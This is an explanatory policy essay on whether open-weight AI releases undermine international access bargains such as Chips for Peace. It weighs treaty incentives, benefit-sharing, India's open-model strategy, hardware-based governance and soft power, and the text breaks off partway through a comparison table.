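# Must leading AI developers stop releasing open-weight models for an international access bargain to work?

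## What an access bargain is and why free models complicate it

An access bargain is an agreement in which states receive access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in return for commitments, such as enforcing safety rules at home or forgoing certain kinds of AI development. Researchers in AI governance have proposed several versions. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build the most capable systems, so the governments of those countries have something other states want. Some developers, however, publish models that anyone can download for free, without a treaty. If these models are nearly as good as the ones on offer, a state may see little reason to make commitments. The bargain may therefore require leading developers to stop publishing their most capable models.

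### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Finding the weights takes long and costly training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Once the model is trained, copying the file costs almost nothing.

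An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a licensee runs. That service might be a chatbot app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. A frontier model, open or closed, is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of any model at the time.

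A model can be open-weight without being open source. Its developer may keep the training data and training code private, and may attach a licence that restricts what users do, as Meta does with Llama. The test is whether people can download the weights or run them locally, as in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026), a study of AI in science. This test suits an access bargain because a developer can bring a legal claim against a user who breaks the licence, but cannot switch off a model the user has already downloaded.

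A developer that hosts a closed model can monitor and cap its usage, spot unusual activity, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, cut off a user or retire the model altogether, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer has none of these powers over that copy. Whoever holds it can retrain it for another purpose, remove the safety mechanisms and pass on the result, and the developer may never find out. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already stored a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere.

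*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, identifies five properties that distinguish open weights. They reach more people, allow more customisation, and let users adapt and run the model on their own machines, but the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. The last two properties are the ones that matter to a negotiator. Under conditional access, the provider can grant, limit or withdraw access depending on whether the recipient keeps its commitments. The provider must therefore be able to exclude states that have not signed, detect when a signatory misuses the model, and cut that signatory off, none of which it can do once it has published the weights.

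Events in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly access to a closed model can be granted and withdrawn. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that on 2 June the American developer Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with frontier cybersecurity skills. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July. The access was revocable but hardly conditional in the sense above, since the order applied to all foreigners, whatever their governments had or had not promised. If Anthropic had published the weights on 2 June, no order could have brought the copies back. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, therefore treats open-weight models as a hedge against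 revocation.

### Chips for Peace

Later writers on access bargains often return to a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes a group of states with the United States and its democratic allies at the core, open to most others willing to accept three commitments, which O'Keefe calls safety regulation, benefit-sharing and nonproliferation. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, holding developers to common safety standards aimed at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe frontier systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls and other tools together to keep nonmembers from developing or obtaining high-risk systems.

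The commitments support each other. Regulation and nonproliferation burden a state, and benefit-sharing compensates it. Nonproliferation protects the rest of the package, because a state outside the group could otherwise build the systems that members have agreed to restrict. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. The precedent is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, explains that under this proposal nations would accept international oversight and limits on weapons development in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology.

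O'Keefe suggests that a joining state could receive subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help tailoring models to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run them, support for building domestic expertise, or cash. The offer has to be generous, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But O'Keefe warns that if a member could leave the agreement and keep shared chips or model weights, the sharing would undermine nonproliferation. The benefits therefore need to be useful to the recipient without undermining nonproliferation if it leaves.

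That warning concerns weights that a provider gives to a member. Weights on a public website create a different problem, because a state can download them without joining. O'Keefe wants to stop nonmembers from acquiring high-risk models by means such as espionage or sale, but a free download would let them acquire such models more easily.

Free models would weaken the penalty of losing access to software, but they would not undo the whole agreement. O'Keefe bases Chips for Peace mainly on hardware, because the United States and its allies can deny states the chips and data centres that frontier development requires, much as nuclear regulation relies on control over highly enriched uranium. A state outside the group could download weights, but it would still need chips to run them at scale, and many more to train a frontier model of its own.

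The proposal also has a gap in its coverage. O'Keefe would leave models without dangerous capabilities outside the agreement, for each member to treat as it likes. This makes sense as safety policy, but such a model can still be useful enough, for running a tax office or writing software, to make the subsidised access less attractive. Restricting open release only on grounds of danger would therefore not necessarily protect the value of the offer.

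Chips for Peace is one of several similar proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists benefit-sharing among the incentives that researchers suggest for bringing in states that aren't at the forefront of AI. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, describes the simplest version of the trade, in which the United States lets allies use its private, cutting-edge models under monitoring, and the allies act at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities with sharing economic gains and transferring technology.

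### Which kinds of sharing need the power to withhold

Not all sharing of AI's benefits is a bargain, and free models do not threaten every kind of sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest account of the options. It distinguishes three things a country or company could share: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished AI systems, and the financial proceeds.

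Free models compete directly only with offers of access to AI models. They are one form of access themselves: Dennis and colleagues list open models alongside apps and APIs as ways of sharing it. A downloadable model does not replace cash, and it makes computing power more useful to a recipient, who needs that power to run the model. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed, so a government that offered it to states that signed would still have something to withhold even if free models were widely available.

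One of the three motives for sharing that the report identifies is inclusive economic growth, so that AI's gains reach low- and middle-income countries and not only the places that build it. A donor with this aim doesn't need to be able to withdraw what it shares. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that benefit-sharing will prove redundant, and they note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Redundancy would be good news for this donor but a serious problem for a negotiator who had hoped to trade access for a signature.

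Others want technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. They see the provider's power to withdraw a benefit as a defect, because a country that had planned around the benefit could end up more vulnerable than before if it were suddenly taken away. Dennis and colleagues also worry about heavy conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, go further and suggest that the notion of "sharing" may itself mirror dependency.

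Only the geopolitical motive requires a benefit the provider can withhold. Dennis and colleagues start from a collective action problem. All states may gain from common safety standards, but each has an incentive to ignore them, particularly if it fears joining would hold back its own AI industry. Making access conditional on participation changes that incentive, provided that states that refuse actually go without the benefit.

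Even within the geopolitical category, not every aim requires the provider to withhold access. A state might give away defensive cybersecurity tools because attacks spread across borders, so protecting others also protects itself. The United States already shares space surveillance data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions, and it would gain nothing by attaching conditions. Withholding becomes necessary when the provider wants a commitment in return, that is, when there is a bargain.

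### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The remedy in dispute is open-release restraint, a commitment not to publish the weights of models above a stated capability threshold, permanently or for a set period. Older and weaker models would stay free. People discussing restraint often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence.

- Restraint is necessary: no access bargain can hold while comparable weights are free. This is a strong claim, and one workable bargain without restraint would refute it. Such a bargain might rest on chips or money, or on closed models far enough ahead of the free ones to be worth signing for.
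- Restraint is helpful: it makes a bargain more attractive or more stable than it would otherwise be. This can be true even if the first claim is false. It is not automatically true, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restriction without governed alternatives may cost governments visibility and bring no proportionate reduction in risk.
- Restraint is sufficient: once the leading developers stop publishing, the bargain will work. This fails if some other developer goes on releasing models of similar quality, or if states do not trust the access on offer. Justen notes that a benefit which the provider can easily revoke needs more credibility behind it than one it cannot.

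Whether open-weight releases must stop depends on how much a state gains by signing, which is the difference between the access on offer and its fallback, meaning what it can have without joining. Justen suggests that the United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, and that these might still be better than anything recipients could otherwise obtain, depending on how closed-off American development becomes. That is hard to achieve when the best closed models are only slightly ahead of the best open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead at less than a year in February 2026. The older the model on offer, the more likely a free one has already caught up.

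Three positions have formed around these claims. The first is that restraint is a precondition, because a state that can download a comparable model has no reason to accept obligations for the use of one. The second is that open release is the better way to share the benefits, since it lets many more people build on, check and profit from AI. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this advantage as "benefit-sharing and diffusion of power". The third is that restraint is a bid for monopoly, in which those who already lead would remove their free competition and then charge for what it used to supply. This suspicion draws on the same values as an open letter on Microsoft's website (2026), which links wider access to AI with competition and with users' control over the technology they rely on.

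## The case that restraint is a precondition

The argument for restraint as a precondition is that few governments will accept the terms of an access bargain if they are comfortable staying out of it.

### When a state signs

Let F be the value to a state of the access on offer, O the value of its fallback, and C the cost to the state of what it gives up. The state gains by signing when

F − O ≥ C

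Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to the provider's frontier model is worth 100 to the state, the best free model is worth 80, and the concession, say a promise not to train large models of its own, means giving up 30. Signing gains the state 20 over staying out, less than the 30 it gives up, so it declines. If the free model were held at 50 and nothing else changed, signing would gain the state 50, and it would accept. The state accepts whenever the free model is worth less than 70.

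The provider offers nothing extra in the second case. The state signs because refusing has become worse. It ends up slightly worse off than before, when it had a free model worth 80. Now it has access worth 100 minus a concession worth 30, which leaves 70. Critics who call restraint a form of deprivation can point to this loss. A provider could get the same signature by raising its offer to 110 or by asking for a concession worth only 20.

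O is the value of a state's best option without signing, which could be a rival's offer rather than a free model. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the United States denies middle powers access to frontier AI that meets their security needs, they should be willing to turn to China. Suppose China offers access worth 75 and asks for little in return. Withholding free models then lowers O only from 80 to 75, the gap is 25, and the American offer still fails. A rival can also raise O on purpose. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, China may already be doing this by releasing near-frontier models to undercut American market share.

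States can also invest in O through their own AI programmes. Justen warns in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that if states expect a reward for slowing these programmes, they may speed them up first to gain bargaining power.

### What being ahead is worth

These numbers stand for value to the state, which doesn't follow test scores very closely. For a lot of everyday work, a model is either good enough or it isn't. The think tank ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business workloads, at a fraction of the price of American closed models. A government that mainly wants AI to process tax returns would put O very close to F, so a negotiator could get little from it in return for access.

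Companies that sell closed models face a commercial version of the same problem. Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge, because customers can switch to a weaker model if prices rise too far, as Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* explains. Its example is the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which costs $1.15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes), against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The limit is evidently quite high, since some users value the stronger model enough to pay more than twenty times as much for it.

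A small lead probably matters most in security. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects attackers to have nearly the best capabilities available, whether from stolen models, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) or near-frontier open models. A country with weaker AI than its adversaries would then have a security deficit "it cannot afford". In such a contest, the second-best model may be worth very little, however well it does on tests. Open release gives a state a better fallback for office work, but it also arms the state's attackers, which makes access to a better model more valuable.

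The case for restraint is strongest when the bargain concerns ordinary economic use and weakest when it concerns cyberdefence. Bargains over cyberdefence may become more common. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects frontier access to become scarce and selective, and criticises middle powers for planning around models that are merely good enough.

### Why restraint takes time to work

Since models keep improving, the gap depends on timing. Suppose the value of the best closed model grows by g points a month, and the best free model lags L months behind it. The free model is then worth what the closed one was worth L months ago, so

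F − O ≈ gL

and the state signs once L reaches C/g. If value grows by 2 points a month, a lag of ten months produces the gap of 20 in the first example. A concession that costs 30 needs a lag of fifteen months.

Restraint works by lengthening L, but only for models that developers have not yet released. Users already have copies of the free model worth 80. If every developer stopped releasing open weights today, that model would stay at 80 while the closed one kept improving, and the gap would reach 30 after five months. The free model would be worth 50 today if developers had stopped fifteen months earlier. A pledge made this year would therefore do little to help a negotiator who needs signatures before the year ends.

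The 80 may not stay at 80 either. *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a call to stop open release before models can do AI research or sustain themselves unaided. One reply objects that people can draw new abilities out of old weights long after release. Meta published Llama-3-405B in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had built a dataset of about 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before answering. Nobody could have done this when Meta released the model. Progress at the frontier can therefore improve the fallback even if developers publish nothing new.

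A provider that offers an older model needs a longer lag. If the model on offer is D months old, the gap shrinks to g(L − D). With a ten-month lag, a six-month-old model leaves a gap of only 8, and the state would not sign until the lag reached 21 months. Justen's suggestion that the United States could share models one to three generations old is more demanding than it looks, at least while free models are close behind.

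Under the formula, however, developers could still release weights eventually. If they released every model fifteen months late, the gap would stay at 30 as long as progress continued at the same rate. A permanent stop would widen the gap every month, which is more than the bargain needs.

Faster progress widens the gap, as a longer lag does. If g doubled to 4 points a month, the existing ten-month lag would produce a gap of 40 points, and the state would sign without any restraint. But C might rise too, because a state gives up more by promising to stop developing AI when AI is improving quickly. A short lag also hurts sellers. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a fast follower stays four months behind and publishes its models, American companies only ever get four months to sell an exclusive model. At 2 points a month, a four-month lag is a gap of 8 points. *International Agreements to Limit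 Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the leading states, whose incentives to sign may depend sensitively on how far the first is ahead of the second.

### Which states restraint would reach

Public release is one of several ways to get a comparable model. A state could also build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, or train its own on the outputs of a closed model (distillation). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assigns each route a constant success rate per period, so the expected wait for a substitute is one divided by the sum of the rates. Withholding a model removes only one route from the sum, so it mainly delays those who lack the others.

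Commey writes about attackers and defenders, but the same arithmetic applies to governments negotiating a treaty. The table compares two imaginary states. For both, open release alone would supply a substitute at a rate of one a year. The first state has few other routes to a substitute, with a combined rate of 0.5 a year. The second has a good intelligence service and capable engineers, and its other routes have a combined rate of 2 a year. As before, value grows by 2 points a month.

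| | Few other routes | Many other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait if developers publish | 8 months | 4 months |
| Expected wait if they withhold | 24 months | 6 months |
| Gap if developers publish | 16 | 8 |
| Gap if they withhold | 48 | 12 |

If the concession costs 30, restraint leads the first state to accept instead of refuse but does not change the second state's answer. This is awkward for a nonproliferation agreement, which most needs the signatures of states that could build or steal dangerous systems. Restraint gives a provider the most power over the states with the fewest alternatives. This result strengthens Wiaterek and Snoeij's concern that strategic benefit-sharing would reinforce American hegemony.

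### Keeping members to their commitments

States also have to keep their promises after they sign. O'Keefe relies on the threat that a member that breaks the rules will lose access. Open-weight models weaken that threat, because an expelled member loses only the difference between F and O.

It turns out that deterring cheats takes a bigger gap than attracting members. Suppose a member breaks its promise in secret, and inspectors catch it with probability p. If it complies, it gets F − C. If it cheats, it saves C and keeps F unless the inspectors catch it, in which case it falls back on O. Compliance pays when

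p(F − O) ≥ C

If the gap is 50 and a state loses 30 by making the concession, inspectors need to catch at least 60% of cheats. With a gap of exactly 30, just enough for the state to sign, they need to catch every one. With a gap of 20, even certain detection would not deter cheating. A bargain could therefore attract enough states to sign and still fail afterwards.

This seems to be the best argument for restraint, and it's harder to answer than the argument about signing. A provider can persuade a state to sign with a one-off payment, but once the state has the money, the payment doesn't deter it from cheating. To deter cheating, the provider needs something it can still take away.

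States can also prepare for expulsion. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends that governments keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, and the capacity to run them, because a producing state might later restrict open models as well as closed ones. A government that followed this advice would have a substitute before negotiations began. Later restraint could make that copy outdated but could not remove it. The calculation leaves out other penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of chips, and a bargain with enough of those could work with a smaller gap between the substitute and the models members can use.

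### Where the premises come from

This argument has to be assembled from the work of several writers, none of whom draws its conclusion. Justen describes conditional access without discussing open-weight models. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, described below, restricts training and chips. Other writers want to restrict open-weight models because they are dangerous.

Justen describes what a provider would offer. The United States could share narrow models, for healthcare or supply chains, rather than general ones. It could filter the answers, monitor use in real time or audit it periodically, slow the model down, limit how many copies run at once, or keep the power to cut the recipient off. Justen treats giving the recipient frontier weights or unmonitored access to the best models as "power-sharing", a bigger concession that changes the balance between the two states.

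Each of these precautions protects the provider but makes the offer less valuable. If monitoring, filters and speed limits reduce a model's value from 100 to 85, its lead over a free model worth 80 shrinks from 20 points to 5, even though the underlying models are as far apart as before. A state that cares about privacy might prefer the free model even if it is noticeably weaker. The case for restraint is therefore stronger than a comparison of capabilities alone would suggest.

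*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that leverage depends on scarcity. It describes a "strategy of leverage" in which Washington trades chips and model weights for commitments, such as reporting AI incidents, securing weights against theft or setting up a national AI safety institute. The strategy requires an accurate view of what the goods are worth. If American officials overestimate how scarce their technology is, they may lose the deal, give up market share to China and alienate the partner country.

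*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the closest thing to treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic computer calculations. DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model.

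No article of the draft directly bans developers from publishing weights. The training cap makes such a ban less urgent, because there would be no new models above the cap to publish, but the draft would still let a company release a stronger model it trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public. They think governments can stop large modifications, so they limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. The upgrade of Llama-3-405B would have needed far less compute than that.

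The draft's main inducement to join is access to hardware. Members may own and run AI chips under supervision, while sales to nonmembers face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues add that members could also stop nonmembers from renting chips remotely or using AI models through APIs. Blocking API access would hurt a nonmember only if it could not download a similar model, so this measure depends on the premise of the precondition argument, although Scher and colleagues do not make that connection. They suggest working with China on standards for open-weight models, but those standards would cover risks such as biological weapons.

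Among writers who want to restrict open-weight models because they consider them dangerous, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, comes closest to an argument about bargaining. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the United States to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. American law could reach the hosting sites and cloud companies that most users depend on, but reaching other channels would require cooperation with China. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more leverage in those talks if every model, open or closed, had to meet American safety rules before entering the American market, because exempting open models would remove an incentive for China to cooperate.

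That claim is about leverage, but the good on offer is market access. MacCarthy also calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. Developers' own tests also focus on danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes OpenAI's promise to test a planned open-weight model against its protocol for risks such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. The precondition argument would have developers withhold harmless models too, because they are useful, which is much harder to ask of them than withholding dangerous ones.

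### Whether a bargain could rest on other goods

If the provider adds something that weights do not supply, worth X to the state, the state signs when F + X − O ≥ C. With the original numbers (100, 80 and 30), an extra good worth 10 is enough for the state to sign, and developers can keep publishing weights.

Justen lists several possible inducements: money, energy infrastructure, help against terrorism, military protection and a say in how the United States tests its frontier models. Computing power is the most natural candidate, since free models make it more useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" built around computing power and modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

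At least one access deal has gone ahead while developers were releasing capable open-weight models. Washington approved a partnership between Microsoft and G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates, after negotiating terms with Abu Dhabi. According to Winter-Levy, the deal reportedly included security protocols, and G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. Microsoft needed American licences to ship the components, so Washington could withhold hardware, which, unlike open-weight models, can't be downloaded. The reported concessions did not include giving up AI development, which would presumably be a bigger concession for a state. Still, the deal is enough to refute the strong claim that no access bargain can work without restraint.

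Offering other goods also has problems. Dennis and colleagues note that redistributing the resources for AI development could slow progress at the frontier, and that sharing financial proceeds is the most flexible option for recipients but hard to implement. Justen worries that a state with enough shared chips might train models to rival America's, and suggests restricting the chips to running existing models. Money is difficult to take back from a recipient that cheats, unless the provider pays in instalments.

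The provider also has to supply a better offer to every state that joins. If fifty states each need an extra 10 points, it has to find 500 points' worth of chips, money or protection. Restraint lowers the fallback of all fifty at once and costs the provider's treasury almost nothing, because the losses fall on the developers and the people who would have used the free models. A government that can't or won't fund better offers may therefore find restraint very attractive, but one that is willing to provide chips, money or protection doesn't strictly need it.

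## The case that open release is itself the better way to share benefits

Supporters of open release object that withholding weights would take away the most dependable benefit a provider can give. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take the model back from a country that has downloaded it, raise its price or threaten to cut off access. Recipients may prefer open weights for these reasons, which are also why negotiators dislike them.

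### A benefit nobody can take back

Rich countries often fail to deliver the aid they promise. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on it, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, spent more than that. Dennis and colleagues expect poorer countries to be sceptical of promises to share AI too, especially because international commitments are hard to enforce. Publishing a model avoids this problem because recipients get the whole benefit on the day of release.

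Open release also leaves less room for coercion, which Dennis and colleagues think could happen in two ways. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the controls in exchange for concessions. Or it could share generously until another country's public services relied on its models, then threaten to withdraw them. A provider that stops publishing models and offers access to governments that sign a treaty is doing something very similar to the first. The state in the earlier example, which signs and still ends up worse off than it was with the free model, makes concessions to regain only part of what it already had.

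This complaint applies only if the developer would otherwise have released the model's weights. A company that never planned to release its best model openly takes nothing away by offering conditional access to it.

### What recipients gain and what they still pay for

Open release most obviously saves users the access fee. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading API, a million tokens in and a million out, cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

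The saving may not last, because hosted models are getting cheaper too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Users of a downloaded model must also pay for the computing power to run it, and many countries have very little. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with GPUs, the chips that large models mostly run on. Governments elsewhere can download smaller, less capable versions that run on ordinary servers.

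Control over data is a more durable advantage. A health ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep patients' records in the country instead of sending them to a foreign company through its API.

Holding the weights also makes it easier to adapt a model to local languages, since an API customer can retrain a model only as far as the provider allows. Some open models already support many languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly cover 119 languages and dialects, including Burmese and Urdu, compared with twelve for Meta's Llama 4, according to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment article on promoting American AI abroad. The article acknowledges that Chinese developers may simply be more willing to make bold claims.

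Open weights make a country only partly independent of the supplier. The think tank Chatham House judges that middle powers are significantly better off relying on foreign open models than on foreign proprietary ones, but that they may still end up dependent. A country can keep its copy of a model forever, but it needs someone to keep publishing better ones, which isn't guaranteed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open-weight models, calls the long-term viability of their developers' commercial strategies uncertain.

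### How India uses open models

Dennis and colleagues give India as their example of open models helping a poorer country. Building Indian applications on open-source models is a core part of the government's IndiaAI programme. A team that starts from a trained model can skip the most expensive step and spend its money on an application, such as a farming adviser that speaks Marathi.

According to *Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief published jointly with the IndiaAI Mission, open weights make a model cheaper to build on, easier to customise and easier to inspect, but they don't let anyone reproduce it. That would take the training data and details of the training process. An Indian team can therefore adapt a foreign open-weight model without learning how to make the next one.

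This may be why India is also paying for models of its own. The government's Press Information Bureau lists Sarvam AI as one of 12 organisations chosen to build them. Sarvam is receiving about 2.5 billion rupees in money and computing power for language and speech models in Indian languages. Gupta and colleagues report that it will release its model under an open-source licence. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government warns that relying solely on foreign models risks leaving Indian languages and cultures underrepresented, and that those models' biases could spread to every application built on them. Retraining a downloaded model could reduce this risk but might not remove it.

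India would therefore enter a negotiation with free foreign models, domestic ones and a policy of relying less on outsiders. If leading developers stopped releasing open-weight models, India would lose only future foreign releases.

India also hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and 91 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs supports open-source AI applications "where appropriate" and takes note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely. The endorsements show that openness is popular among governments, but the declaration doesn't commit any of them to publishing a frontier model.

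### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds a safety argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. If states restrict open models without offering a governed alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, countries to depend more on foreign clouds, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors would then see very little of the activity they could partly see before.

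The evidence for this comes from related cases. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. In both cases, people got around a ban on something already in circulation. If a developer withheld a model's weights, nobody else would have them to smuggle unless someone stole them. Users could still switch to any developer that kept releasing weights, which is probably the more serious form of displacement.

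Gomes's paper makes a good case against withholding models and offering nothing in return, but a weaker one against withholding them and making a generous offer. Gomes expects that restriction combined with monitored cloud services and subsidised access would keep more activity where auditors can see it, although some people would still evade them. An access bargain would combine roughly these measures. States that refused the offer would still face restriction without an alternative, so displacement would be worst among the states that most need watching under a nonproliferation agreement.

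### Governing the chips instead of the weights

Gomes would rather let weights circulate and govern the hardware that runs them. The main proposal is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would seal AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that checks how they are used. The processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

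- Training runs above a set size must leave a signed record of the computing power and hardware they used.
- Models at roughly the current frontier must be tied to verified installations, so that nobody can copy them without authorisation.
- Chips must periodically prove that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they miss a deadline.

Gomes's rule for frontier models is hard to reconcile with open release. If a model may run only on verified installations and nobody may copy it without authorisation, it isn't open-weight in the usual sense, even if anyone can download the file. The proposal would keep smaller models open, but for frontier models, which are the subject of the dispute over restraint, it looks more like licensed access.

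The periodic checks also restore the power to withdraw access. Gomes acknowledges that a remote off switch could deter even allied countries, and that governments could use one to suppress research or favour particular companies. The paper's safeguards include requiring several parties to authorise any shutdown, keeping tamper-evident logs and giving civil society groups formal seats in the oversight system.

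Nobody could base a bargain on this hardware soon, because older chips will keep running for years without the new controls. Most existing systems for secure, verifiable computing also use ordinary processors, and in one set of tests that Gomes cites, GPUs ran DeepSeek models about twelve times faster than those processors on average. If the technology did mature, it would help negotiators as well as supporters of openness, because a state that broke its promises would keep its downloaded weights but its chips might no longer run them properly.

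### Influence for the country that publishes

Governments also have self-interested reasons to favour open release. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, argued in *Geopolitical Considerations* that if other countries could build on American open models, they would have less reason to develop their own or adopt a rival's. It said widespread use would also help the United States set global norms for AI and strengthen ties with partners that support open models, such as South Korea, France and Poland. But it warned that rival militaries could use the models, and that open release could undercut controls on chip exports.

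China has since gained much of the influence that NTIA hoped for. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, reports that people across Africa use Chinese models far more than American ones.

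A Just Security article concludes that stopping American open releases would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. It argues that most governments and universities can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open models they can get, and the country that supplies them will have lasting influence over standards and security. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to support open models more strongly and encourage permissive licences.

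However, downloads are a rough measure of influence. Just Security concedes that they don't by themselves lead to products or revenue. It is also unclear how long the influence lasts. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. But China overtook the United States within about two years of NTIA's analysis, so another country could presumably overtake China.

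The influence argument also conflicts with the independence argument. The developer's country has little influence over a government that can run and modify a model without ever dealing with the developer again, and any influence that country does have means the recipient is less independent than it thought.

Sharma (2026), who teaches law at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China's leverage comes from everything around the free model: cloud services, chips, training programmes and the next release. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement if they use its Kimi K3 model. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa.

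Sharma compares this with a 2006 telecoms deal in which the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network without demanding economic reforms. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to win some back.

The comparison is imperfect because a country can replace a model much more easily than a phone network. Sharma accepts that dependence on Chinese models is shallow as long as a ministry could retrain on an American one in a few months. That dependence would deepen if engineers' skills and a government's software came to rely on one family of models.

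### Four ways to offer the same model

A provider that wants to share a model with another country has options between selling access and publishing the weights. It could subsidise a hosted service, or license the weights to a government that promises not to pass them on.

| | Conditions | Withdrawal | Control of misuse | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Provider can set them and change them later | Immediate | Provider can filter, monitor and block users | Full usage fees |
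| Subsidised service | As for a hosted service, plus conditions on the subsidy | Immediate, for the service or just the subsidy | As for a hosted service | Lower fees, with a donor or the provider paying the rest |
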